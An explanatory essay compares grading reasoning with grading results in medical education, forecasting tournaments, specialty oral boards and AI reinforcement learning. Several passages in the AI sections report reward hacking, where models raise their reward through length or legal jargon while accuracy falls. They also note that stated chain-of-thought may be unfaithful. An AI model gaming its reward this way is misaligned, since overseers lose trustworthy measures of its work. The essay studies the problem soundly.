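# Grading reasoning versus grading results in professional education and in AI training

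## What it means to grade reasoning or to grade results

Medical schools, law schools and armed forces have to judge how well people make decisions, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models have to judge the same of their models. Outcome grading scores only the result, such as the diagnosis, the legal answer or the outcome of the mission. Process grading, usually called process supervision in AI training, scores the reasoning or the steps that led to the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) sets out the contrast for language models. It uses "process-based" for methods that supervise every step, including the last one, which states the answer. Outcome grading and process grading give different grades whenever bad reasoning leads to a right answer or good reasoning leads to a wrong one.

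In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman comes to hospital after three days of growing breathlessness. She has had high blood pressure for years, she flew home from a long trip a week ago, and her left calf is a little more swollen than her right. Three explanations are plausible before testing: heart failure, in which the heart pumps poorly and fluid backs up into the lungs; a pulmonary embolism, or blood clot in the lung; and pneumonia. She turns out to have heart failure. Her chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs, a blood marker of heart strain is high, and a CT scan finds no clot. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows a regular rhythm with a few extra beats.

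Four students write up the case. Ines diagnoses heart failure from the X-ray, the blood marker and the clear scan. Tom also diagnoses heart failure, but he mistakes the extra beats for atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that can cause strokes, and blames the heart failure on it. On a ward he would prescribe a blood thinner that the patient does not need. Ruth has to answer from the admission notes, before any result is back. She ranks a clot first because of the flight and the calf, with heart failure close behind, and asks for the scan that would tell them apart. Karl has all the results, but he fixes on the flight, overlooks the clear scan and also answers "clot". Outcome grading gives Ines and Tom the same mark, and Ruth and Karl the same mark.

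In all four cases, the examiner reads stated reasoning, meaning the reasons a person or model gives. These may differ from what produced the decision. Ines's explanation has no faults, but she may have settled on heart failure because the last four breathless patients on her ward had it, and worked out the explanation afterwards. Stated reasoning is faithful when it reflects what produced the decision. Faithfulness is separate from soundness. Tom's explanation is wrong about the ECG, but it may be entirely faithful to how he reached his diagnosis.

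### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

Suppose 100 answers to cases like this one fall out as follows.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 (like Ines) | 15 (like Tom) | 75 |
| Wrong answer | 10 (like Ruth) | 15 (like Karl) | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of 100 answers, outcome grading rewards the 75 that are correct, including 15 that rest on unsound reasoning. It penalises the other 25, although 10 of them were soundly reasoned. Grading only the reasoning would reward 70 answers, including those 10 wrong ones.

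The figures are made up, and the real ones depend heavily on who is answering. In *Guessing right*, Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) had 148 medical students work through virtual patients, most of them short of breath, each designed to leave three possible diagnoses after the history. The students reached 1,135 correct diagnoses. Their written justifications were correct for 92% of these and contained an error, such as a misread ECG, for 7%; the remaining 1% were guesses. In the heart failure case, only 70% of the justifications were correct. The figure for guessing is probably too low, because Braun and colleagues counted a guess only when the student admitted to one. They counted a student who guessed and then wrote a plausible justification as having reasoned correctly.

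The share of AI models' right answers that are unsound ranges from small to very large, and much of the variation comes from how "unsound" is defined. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were right and free of error, 24 were right but had at least one false step, and 83 were wrong. If any false step makes a solution unsound, 16% of the right answers were unsound. But the argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24, or about 1% of all right answers. In the other 22, the model had repaired the mistake, made it on a path it later dropped, or made it in a side remark or a calculation that the answer did not depend on.

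Mathematicians' standards have the opposite effect. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models got 117 of 146 competition problems right, and human graders accepted the reasoning behind just under half of those. They accepted none of the reasoning behind the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. These graders counted incomplete arguments against the models, whereas Yeadon and colleagues allowed an omitted proof as long as nothing false followed.

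There is also evidence that good answers and good reasoning usually occur together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores over 3,033 case-model pairs, and takes this to rule out superficial pattern-matching. That conclusion goes too far, because the reasoning was a justification that the models had to supply for their diagnoses, and a model that has the right diagnosis by whatever route is in a good position to justify it well. Still, the correlation suggests that answers like Tom's are a minority in ordinary hospital cases.

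Ruth's combination of a wrong answer and sound reasoning almost never occurs in mathematics or physics. A valid derivation from true premises cannot end in a false answer, and all 83 wrong solutions in the physics study contained a reasoning error. The combination occurs in fields where people must decide before they have all the facts, as they normally do in medicine, litigation and war. Ruth's scan will come back clear and she will move on to heart failure. *Uncovering the relation between clinical reasoning and diagnostic accuracy*, another study of virtual patients, found that reasoning differed most between learners who eventually found the diagnosis, however many attempts they took, and learners who gave up and asked for the solution. A grade on the first attempt does not capture that difference.

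### How a language model learns from a grade

A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each from a range of likely continuations. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the model determine which continuations are likely. Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward is a single number with no explanation attached, whereas a tutor can tell Tom that he misread the ECG.

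The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a simple version. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's reward depended on whether the final result was correct, apart from a small formatting requirement, and the training program then compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the average, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the right answers and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. After 10,400 training rounds with 32 questions each, the model's accuracy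 on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Most of the text in such an answer is chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Developers have models write it mainly because it improves their performance, as Yeadon and colleagues note, but a person or another model can also read and grade it. It is the model's stated reasoning and, like a student's, may not be faithful.

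DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Training this way would reinforce a model's misreading of the ECG along with its diagnosis if it answered as Tom did, and would suppress its careful weighing of the evidence if it answered as Ruth did. Over many questions, some of this corrects itself, because misreading ECGs leads to wrong answers in other cases, and training on those cases weakens the habit. The unsound habits that survive are the ones that don't lead to wrong answers on the training questions.

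### Reliability and validity

How far anyone can trust a grade depends partly on its reliability, which in educational testing means how consistent scores would be across different examiners, cases or occasions. If one examiner passes Tom's write-up and another fails it over the ECG, the grade depends partly on who read it.

Results are usually easier to grade reliably than reasoning. In the physics study, physicists and AI models separately annotated the solutions. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of solutions, and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%. Where both named a first false step, they picked the same one about half the time. Annotators also disagreed about reasoning in Uesato and colleagues' study of school arithmetic problems. For one model, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was 2.1% if two annotators had to see the fault,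 and 22.8% if one was enough.

Validity is how well the evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and its proposed use, according to the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly. Shepard (2016) stresses that interpretation and use form one idea. No test is therefore valid in itself. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, because antigen levels are often high in men without cancer and this leads to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for following patients after treatment.

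Cook and Hatala also describe a scheme, due to the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that divides the argument for validity into four inferences. For Ines, the first is that her mark reflects what she did on this case. The second is that her marks on several cases reflect how she would do across the range of such cases, and the third is that this reflects how she would do with real patients. The fourth is that this is a good enough basis for the decision at hand, such as letting her work unsupervised. An answer key can make the first inference look perfect while leaving the other three unsettled. The key may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

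### Three uses of a grade

If validity depends on use, the same grade can be valid for one purpose but not for another. Grades of reasoning and of results have three main uses.

One is selection, such as choosing which students to license, which model to deploy, or which of several answers to keep. Grades then only have to rank better candidates above worse ones, and outcome grading can do that even though it misjudges Tom and Ruth. In the table, 86% of soundly reasoned answers were right, compared with 50% of unsoundly reasoned ones. If those rates hold, a candidate who reasons soundly in 90 of 100 cases will get about 82 right, and one who does so in 50 will get about 68. Over enough cases, the individual misjudgements largely average out.

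Feedback is more demanding, because the learner needs to know what to change. If a teacher marked only the diagnosis, Tom would conclude that his reasoning was fine and Ruth that she should have reasoned differently. Braun and colleagues traced half of the faulty justifications behind correct diagnoses to gaps in students' knowledge of how disease works, and 30% to weaknesses in diagnostic skills such as reading test results. A teacher would treat those two problems differently but couldn't identify either from the diagnosis alone.

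Students study for whatever the exam rewards, though they can ignore a mark they think is unfair. In reinforcement learning, the grade is a reward that directly changes the model, thousands of times over, and the model has no way to ignore it.

### Why a measure that works for selection can fail in training

The rates of 86% and 50% describe how one group of students reasoned. Selecting among those students doesn't change how they reason, but training can. Suppose that 80 of the 100 cases in a question bank are heart failure. A learner who answers "heart failure" every time scores 80 without any reasoning, five more than the students in the table. When an examiner is selecting among students, this matters only if one of them already uses the trick. In training, however, any answer that favours heart failure tends to score above its group's average, so the trick becomes more common.

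A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a pattern economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a scoring method works on the sort of answers its designers had in mind, but strong optimisation moves the model towards unusual answers, for which the link between score and quality was never established. The result is gaming, in which the score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

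In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models both for picking answers and for training a language model. Reward models learn to score answers, often from human preferences, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. When 17 reward models were used to train a language model, the score predicted the results much less well, and some of the top scorers often failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to reward models built from a different base model than the one being trained, so gaming need not be the cause. Gaming is a more likely explanation in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where training against a small reward model raised the reward largely by making the answers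 longer. A reward model ten times the size kept their length stable.

In an extreme case from law, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length. In essays that students write unprompted, these features might well accompany diligence. During training the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model wrote until it hit the length limit and never gave an answer. A longer limit might have brought some answers back, but Sahoo and Shenk did not test this, and they had deliberately left correctness out of the reward. Still, they were rewarding the appearance of legal argument, and an examiner who grades reasoning by its outward signs runs the same risk as one who grades only results.

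DeepSeek-AI ran into a milder form of the problem. When it trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming. The company used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

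## Deciding whether to grade reasoning, results or both

Outcome grading and process grading can both go wrong, and which is the safer choice depends on the work. Four features matter most.

| | Favours outcome grading | Favours process grading |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Many, prompt and mostly due to the decision | Few, delayed or heavily affected by luck |
| Failures | Common | Rare |
| Good practice | Disputed, or changing faster than anyone can write it down | Known well enough to specify in advance |
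| The grader | Can check a result but not judge an argument | Can tell sound reasoning from plausible reasoning |

The features often favour different kinds of grading. An intelligence analyst's forecasts may take years to come true or fail, which favours grading reasoning, but experts disagree about what good analysis is, which makes reasoning harder to grade.

### How many results a fair comparison takes

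Suppose one doctor's decisions turn out well in 80% of cases and another's in 70%. The difference is large, but luck can hide it for a long time. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed from each doctor:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the first doctor better at 5% (a one-sided test), and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first term comes to 6.183, the bracket to 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the divisor to 0.01, so n is 228.8, or 229 cases per doctor. A doctor who makes five such decisions a week needs about 46 weeks, and then has to wait for the last results. The calculation is valid only if both doctors see equally difficult patients.

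Comparing two people by their results takes many more cases when the difference between them is smaller or failures are rarer. Telling an 80% success rate from a 75% one takes 860 cases each. Showing that one surgeon loses 1% of patients and another 2%, a twofold difference, takes 1,824 operations each. Sample sizes like these are seldom an obstacle in AI training. DeepSeek-AI's model, for example, wrote 512 answers in every round.

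Grading reasoning can take far fewer cases than grading results. One of the two invented candidates reasoned soundly in 90% of cases and so got about 82% right, while the other reasoned soundly in 50% and so got about 68% right. A grader who sees only results needs between 110 and 120 cases from each candidate to tell them apart. A grader who could judge their reasoning without error would need only about 14, though the formula is rough for numbers that small. The number rises to 48 if the grader misjudges one write-up in five, and to about 115 if the grader misjudges three in ten, which is no better than grading results. The argument for grading reasoning therefore depends heavily on how accurate the graders are.

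Grading more cases doesn't help when the result is a poor measure of the decision's quality. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list several such objections to scoring intelligence analysts on accuracy. A correct warning can prompt action that prevents the event, which makes the warning look false. An expert who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the timing but closer than most colleagues. Some analysts overstate a threat on purpose because underestimating it would do more harm. American intelligence agencies have leaned towards process grading. A 2007 directive sets eight standards for analysis, and the only one about accuracy includes the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish. Tetlock and Mellers report that supporters of outcome grading reply that a rough measure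 with known faults is much better than none.

### Outcome bias

The calculation above treats a grader's mistakes as random, but they are not random if the grader knows how the case ended. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

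Every student rated both versions, which were far apart in the questionnaire. Across seven pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect.

Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count did little to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students about this afterwards, and seven said that outcomes were irrelevant to the quality of a decision. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

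Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, because students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

The bias also affected whom students trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing card decks for both of them, with red cards winning. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, so a classmate who lost both draws had decided better than one who won both. Even so, after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After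 two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These experiments used small groups of students at one university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people and again found the main result, that outcomes changed the ratings.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. After a disaster, a grader who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that someone overlooked a warning. Baron and Hershey argue that this inference is no longer justified once the grader has all the information the decision-maker had. They suggest re-analysing bad outcomes from the decision-maker's position at the time. Where an examiner controls the paperwork, it is safer to withhold the outcome until the answer has been marked. Ruth's examiner should read her answer alongside the admission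 notes and learn about the clear scan only after marking it.

### People who expect to answer for their reasoning

People may also make decisions differently when they know how they will be graded. Psychologists call it process accountability when people expect to justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability when they expect to be judged only on the result.

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who expected to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities than people who expected to answer for their accuracy. Good calibration means, for example, that about 70% of the events someone calls 70% likely happen. The benefit was narrower than later citations suggest. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and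 von Helversen, 2017), answering for procedure in the 1996 study did not improve overall accuracy. It improved calibration in one experiment and, in the other, the ability to separate events that would happen from those that would not. It also led people to use irrelevant information more often.

The type of task matters too. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found an advantage for process accountability in simple tasks but not in complex ones. The full account is in de Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*. In the first study, 131 students made 120 predictions of how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, and saw the true figure after each. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. In the simple task, which psychologists call elemental, each feature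 added a fixed amount:

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

where a, b and c are each 1 or 0, and a little random error is added. In the complex task, called configural, features mattered only in combination. Phones with all three favourable features and phones with none were equally unpopular, and phones with a mixture did better.

Students who expected an interview about their strategy predicted more accurately in the simple task than students who expected a score for accuracy. The two groups did not differ significantly in the complex task. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to justify a judgement pushes people to look for a rule about each feature. Such rules work when features simply add up. Otherwise, people do better by remembering similar cases, and expecting an interview did not help them do that. A second study, with 87 students, showed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10,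 the average error in the simple task was 2.46 under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. The students who benefited were those who scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning.

In their review of this research, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) write that outcome accountability raised performance in the complex task. The data show only that process accountability lost its advantage there.

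An experiment that compares process accountability with outcome accountability can't show whether the first helps or the second harms. Hoffmann and colleagues instead compared process accountability with no accountability. Their participants learned to estimate the toxicity of cartoon bugs over 250 trials, 144 people in a complex task and 110 in a simple one. After 20 of the trials, some had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. Having to explain made no difference to accuracy in either task, and slightly lowered people's confidence on the trials they had to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have done the harm in earlier experiments. They also acknowledge that 20 explanations may be too few to change anyone's approach, and that every participant was paid for accuracy.

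De Langhe describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that shows how such harm could arise. Participants judged from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours, and the experimenters gave them a rule that would be right 70% of the time. Participants who were paid for accuracy were more likely to abandon the rule, and they did worse. When results are noisy, a sound method fails often enough that people are tempted to look for a better one.

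Hoffmann and colleagues also scored how much information each explanation contained. Those scores had almost no correlation with the size of people's errors (−0.03 and −0.16). A process grade based on those explanations would have been nearly useless for identifying the most accurate judges.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to a profession. Patil and colleagues observe that participants in most of these experiments did not know what their evaluators considered good procedure, so their safest course was to think carefully and even-handedly. Employees usually know which practices their organisation approves of and can conform even when those practices are poor. The findings also need more checking. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, notes an almost complete lack of independent replications and cites a failed attempt to replicate one of the best-known results, that process accountability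 makes people less inclined to keep funding a failing project.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, ran the largest experiment from August 2014 to June 2015 with 1,850 forecasters. The team told them what good procedure was, and the experiment lasted long enough for them to learn from their results. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They gave probabilities with written justifications and could revise both until the question closed.

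The three main groups took 90 minutes of training in guidelines that had improved accuracy in earlier years, such as checking how often similar events had happened. The project then told one group, chosen at random, that it would be judged only on accuracy, a second only on process, and a third on both equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it depended on how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links their justifications contained, how many news stories they opened on the site, and how many substantial comments they wrote. The researchers chose these four behaviours because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviours counted. The other half came from ratings by forecasters elsewhere in the tournament, who were not competing with the people they rated. They rated each comment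 from one to five for how useful it was to their own forecasts and how well it applied the guidelines. Each comment received about 11 ratings on average, and the project corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and the share of times that reading a comment led the rater to revise a forecast.

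| Graded on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

Forecasters graded on process made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive comments. When readers revised their forecasts in response to a comment, the revision improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from. Process-graded forecasters therefore spread more useful knowledge by prompting more revisions, although each revision helped no more than one prompted by an outcome-graded forecaster.

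Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that results taught forecasters things the guidelines did not contain. Box-ticking is a less likely explanation, because forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, and this relationship was as strong in the process group as in the others. Differences in feedback may have contributed, since the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group received its scores monthly, without peer ratings for the first three months. However, both groups learned how the questions had turned out.

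A control group that was held accountable for neither its reasoning nor its results scored 0.41, much worse than any other group. The project recruited this group separately, through press coverage, and gave it no training. Because people were not randomly assigned to it, the gap may partly reflect who joined. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, since outcome-graded forecasters in a side comparison scored 0.28 with training and 0.27 without.

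The researchers tried only one design for each kind of grading, and they acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have put the process group ahead. The setting also suited outcome grading unusually well because it had more than 130 questions, each with a definite answer within months, and few doctors, lawyers or officers get feedback like that.

### Combining the two

In the tournament, individual forecasters graded on both reasoning and results were about as accurate as those graded only on results, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. An even split is a reasonable starting point for teams whose members rely on each other's explanations, though the researchers chose it only as a neutral setting and expect the best ratio to vary with the task.

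Graders can also use results to decide which practices deserve marks. A single doctor may take a year to reach 229 cases, but a hospital with 50 doctors reaches that number in a week. Over a few years, the hospital can find out which habits go with good results and then grade each doctor on those habits. The Good Judgment Project built half of its process score this way. The score still fell short as a target, so anyone who copies the method needs to keep checking the score against results after people know they are graded on it.

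That check matters because people game the two kinds of grade differently. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and payments to make profits rise. Analysts graded on accuracy could similarly pad their record with easy predictions. People graded on process may put their effort into looking rigorous. If a hospital's marks for reasoning rise for several years while comparable patients fare no better, the hospital has good reason to doubt the marks.

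## Examining doctors aloud: oral boards and case defenses

An oral examiner can ask candidates to explain the reasoning behind their answers, which someone marking a written examination can't do. American medicine still uses oral examinations to certify many of its specialists. Private bodies called boards award the certificates, and many hospitals won't hire a doctor without one. State authorities separately grant and revoke medical licenses. Rowe, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Oral Board Examination Accommodations Among Specialties*, counted 16 specialties in which candidates must pass both an oral and a written examination. Some boards ask about invented patients, and others make candidates defend their treatment of real ones.

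### A standardized oral examination, step by step

The American Board of Anesthesiology has held oral examinations since 1939, and in roughly their present form since 1961, according to its page *Begin Certification* (2024). According to the board's *What to Expect for Your APPLIED Exam* (2024), candidates get 20 minutes to study a short description of a patient, called the stem, and then spend 35 minutes with two examiners. They then get 10 minutes with a second stem and another 35 minutes with two new examiners. If a candidate knows an examiner, the board sends a replacement.

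Suppose the stem describes the woman with heart failure a year later. She is 71 and has broken her hip, and the surgeon wants to operate tomorrow. An examiner asks whether the candidate would delay the operation for an ultrasound scan of her heart. A bare "no" earns little credit. The candidate should explain that the scan is worth waiting for only if it could change the anaesthetic, and that lying in bed with a broken hip brings risks such as pneumonia and clots. He then chooses a spinal injection, which numbs the lower body and lets her breathe on her own. The examiner asks what worries him about that choice. He has to say that a spinal widens the blood vessels and can make blood pressure drop sharply, which a weak heart tolerates badly, and explain how he would prevent the drop.

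Then, as the surgeon presses cement into the thigh bone, the patient's blood pressure falls to 60/35 and her oxygen level drops. Cementing can force fat and marrow into the lungs, but a clot, a heart attack or hidden bleeding could cause similar signs. The candidate has to say what he would do first, which cause he thinks most likely, and what finding would change his mind. If he settles on the cement at once, the examiner can report that the first drug has had no effect and ask what he would do now. A memorised rule about spinal anaesthetics and weak hearts would not help him much in answering these questions.

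Examiners cannot grade this candidate by his results, because the script determines what happens to the patient. They therefore avoid the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, and can grade only the plan and the reasons for it. Keegan, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Psychometric Properties*, list four tasks on which the board assesses candidates: evaluation before the operation, management during it, care afterwards, and additional topics. The board looks for judgement, adaptability to unexpected changes, organisation and presentation of information. Presentation matters because the job involves explaining decisions to surgeons, but grading it means that a fluent candidate may score above an equally sound one who speaks haltingly.

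Emergency medicine used a more detailed scheme until this year. *Early validity and reliability evidence for the American Board of Emergency Medicine* (Chudnofsky, Reisdorff and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which the examiner played the patient, the nurse or a consultant and then gave eight ratings from 1 to 8. Most of the ratings covered the work itself, such as gathering data, solving problems and understanding the disease, and one covered the outcome of the care. In 2020 the board added a structured interview, in which examiners regularly asked candidates for their rationale and marked each of about 25 points as earned or not.

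### Correcting for harsh examiners and hard tasks

The anaesthesiology board corrects for differences in examiners' strictness with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model in which each influence on a rating is a "facet":

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an examiner gives rating k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the rating one step below. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁. B is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the task and C the severity of the examiner. Fₖ is the difficulty of the step from rating k − 1 to rating k. All four are in the same unit, the logit, so an examiner who is one logit stricter lowers the odds as much as a task that is one logit harder.

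In Keegan and colleagues' data, the average candidate in the in-person examination had an ability of 2.86 logits, and examiners' severity averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has average difficulty (D = 0) and the step between two adjacent ratings has Fₖ = 2. With an examiner one standard deviation more lenient than average, the log-odds of the higher rating over the lower are 2.86 + 0.73 − 2 = 1.59, or odds of 4.9 to 1. An average candidate who receives one of those two ratings therefore gets the higher one 83% of the time. With an examiner one standard deviation stricter than average, the log-odds are 0.13, and the figure falls to 53%.

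The computer estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the ratings. It can distinguish a strict examiner from a weak candidate only because examiners share candidates. If one examiner keeps giving lower ratings than colleagues who heard the same answers, the computer raises its estimate of that examiner's severity and adjusts its estimates of the candidates' abilities to account for it.

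Having four examiners removes much of the luck in which examiners a candidate gets. The average severity of four examiners drawn at random has a standard deviation of 0.73 ÷ √4, or about 0.37 logits, roughly a fifth of the spread in ability among candidates (1.75). The remaining luck matters most near the pass mark, and most emergency medicine candidates were near it. In 2019 the pass mark was 5.25 on the eight-point scale, and candidates averaged between 5.5 and 5.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If examiners had marked 0.3 points lower, the average candidate would have scored about the pass mark.

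The ICEnet Blog's *More human less machine* (2025) reports that the emergency medicine oral has had reliability above 0.95 for years, and Chudnofsky and colleagues give Rasch coefficients of 0.92 to 0.98. As they define it, however, the coefficient describes how precisely the data separate cases by difficulty, and it rises with the number of people tested. It doesn't show that a candidate would get the same result with other cases. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test agree with one another, is more relevant to a candidate. The board's unpublished alpha for the in-person examination is above 0.85.

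### Defending one's own cases

In a case defense, the examiners ask about patients the candidate has treated, so it matters who picks the cases. Candidates in orthopaedic surgery list every operation they performed over six months, at least 35 in all, according to *The case for decreased surgeon-reported complications due to surgical volume*. Under the rules in the American Board of Orthopaedic Surgery's *2026 ABOS Part II Oral Examination* (2026), the board selects 12 of these, and the candidate presents three to each of four pairs of examiners. Candidates can't drop a case or change the order. They must upload the office note that records the decision to operate, the consent form, the operative note and any notes on complications, and they can't add or alter anything after the deadline.

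Plastic surgeons submit a list of their cases from a nine-month period, and the American Board of Plastic Surgery selects five of them, according to its *Overview of Oral Exam*. In obstetrics and gynaecology, about 30 minutes of each hour of questions come from the candidate's own list. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology warns in its *Case List* that it may audit the list and disqualify anyone who has left out a required case. Without that threat, candidates could influence the selection by omitting their worst cases.

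The office note is valuable because the surgeon wrote it before knowing how the operation would turn out. Examiners can compare it with the explanation they hear months later. If the note gives no reason for operating and the surgeon now offers three, the surgeon may have thought of them later. The note isn't proof of what the surgeon was thinking, especially if the surgeon knew a board might read it.

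Outcome bias can still affect the examiners, who see the follow-up X-rays and any complications. One technique used by the obstetrics board helps with this, although the board doesn't present it as a remedy for bias. After discussing a 48-year-old with a mass near the ovary, the examiner may ask how the candidate would manage the case differently if she were 18 or 78. Those versions of the case are hypothetical, so no outcome can influence the grade, and the candidate can't answer by reciting what happened.

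Real cases also make candidates harder to compare. The Rasch model can estimate the difficulty of a standardized task because many people take the same one. Only one surgeon defends a particular operation, so ratings alone can't show whether a low score reflects a hard case or a weak surgeon, and examiners have to allow for difficulty themselves. The American Board of Orthopaedic Surgery's *ABOS Oral Examinations Scoring Rubric* (2023) has them score from 0 (unacceptable) to 3 (above expected level). For data gathering, a 2 means the history, physical examination and use of imaging were "at the expected level", and examiners are largely responsible for knowing what that level is.

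### Case specificity

A doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly, because clinical decisions depend heavily on knowledge of the particular disease. This is called case specificity. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* (Thampy, Willert and Ramani, 2019) describes how it undermined the patient management problems of the 1970s, written exercises in which candidates chose how to manage a patient. Scores on one problem poorly predicted scores on another, experts disagreed about the right answers, and experienced doctors didn't always outscore junior ones.

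A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how many cases an examination needs:

R = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Thampy and colleagues cite an estimate that a computer test in which learners order investigations for simulated patients and choose a diagnosis would need 15 patients and 180 minutes to reach a reliability of 0.7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies an average correlation of only about 0.13 between scores on any two cases. At that correlation, the total score would have a reliability of 0.24 with two cases and 0.65 with twelve. Reaching 0.8 would take 26 cases and more than five hours.

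Examiners should learn more about how a candidate handles a case from 35 minutes of questioning than from 12 minutes of clicking on a computer. But even if four examiners agreed perfectly about how a candidate managed two patients, the board would still know little about how he would manage a third, and adding examiners to the same case doesn't solve that problem.

Bedside orals were especially prone to this weakness because each candidate examined very few patients, and different candidates saw different patients. The American Board of Internal Medicine gave up its bedside oral in the early 1970s, amid doubts about its reliability, and left the hospitals that train its candidates to assess their clinical skills. A written test can include hundreds of short questions in a day, which largely solves the problem of case specificity, but examiners can't follow up on an answer.

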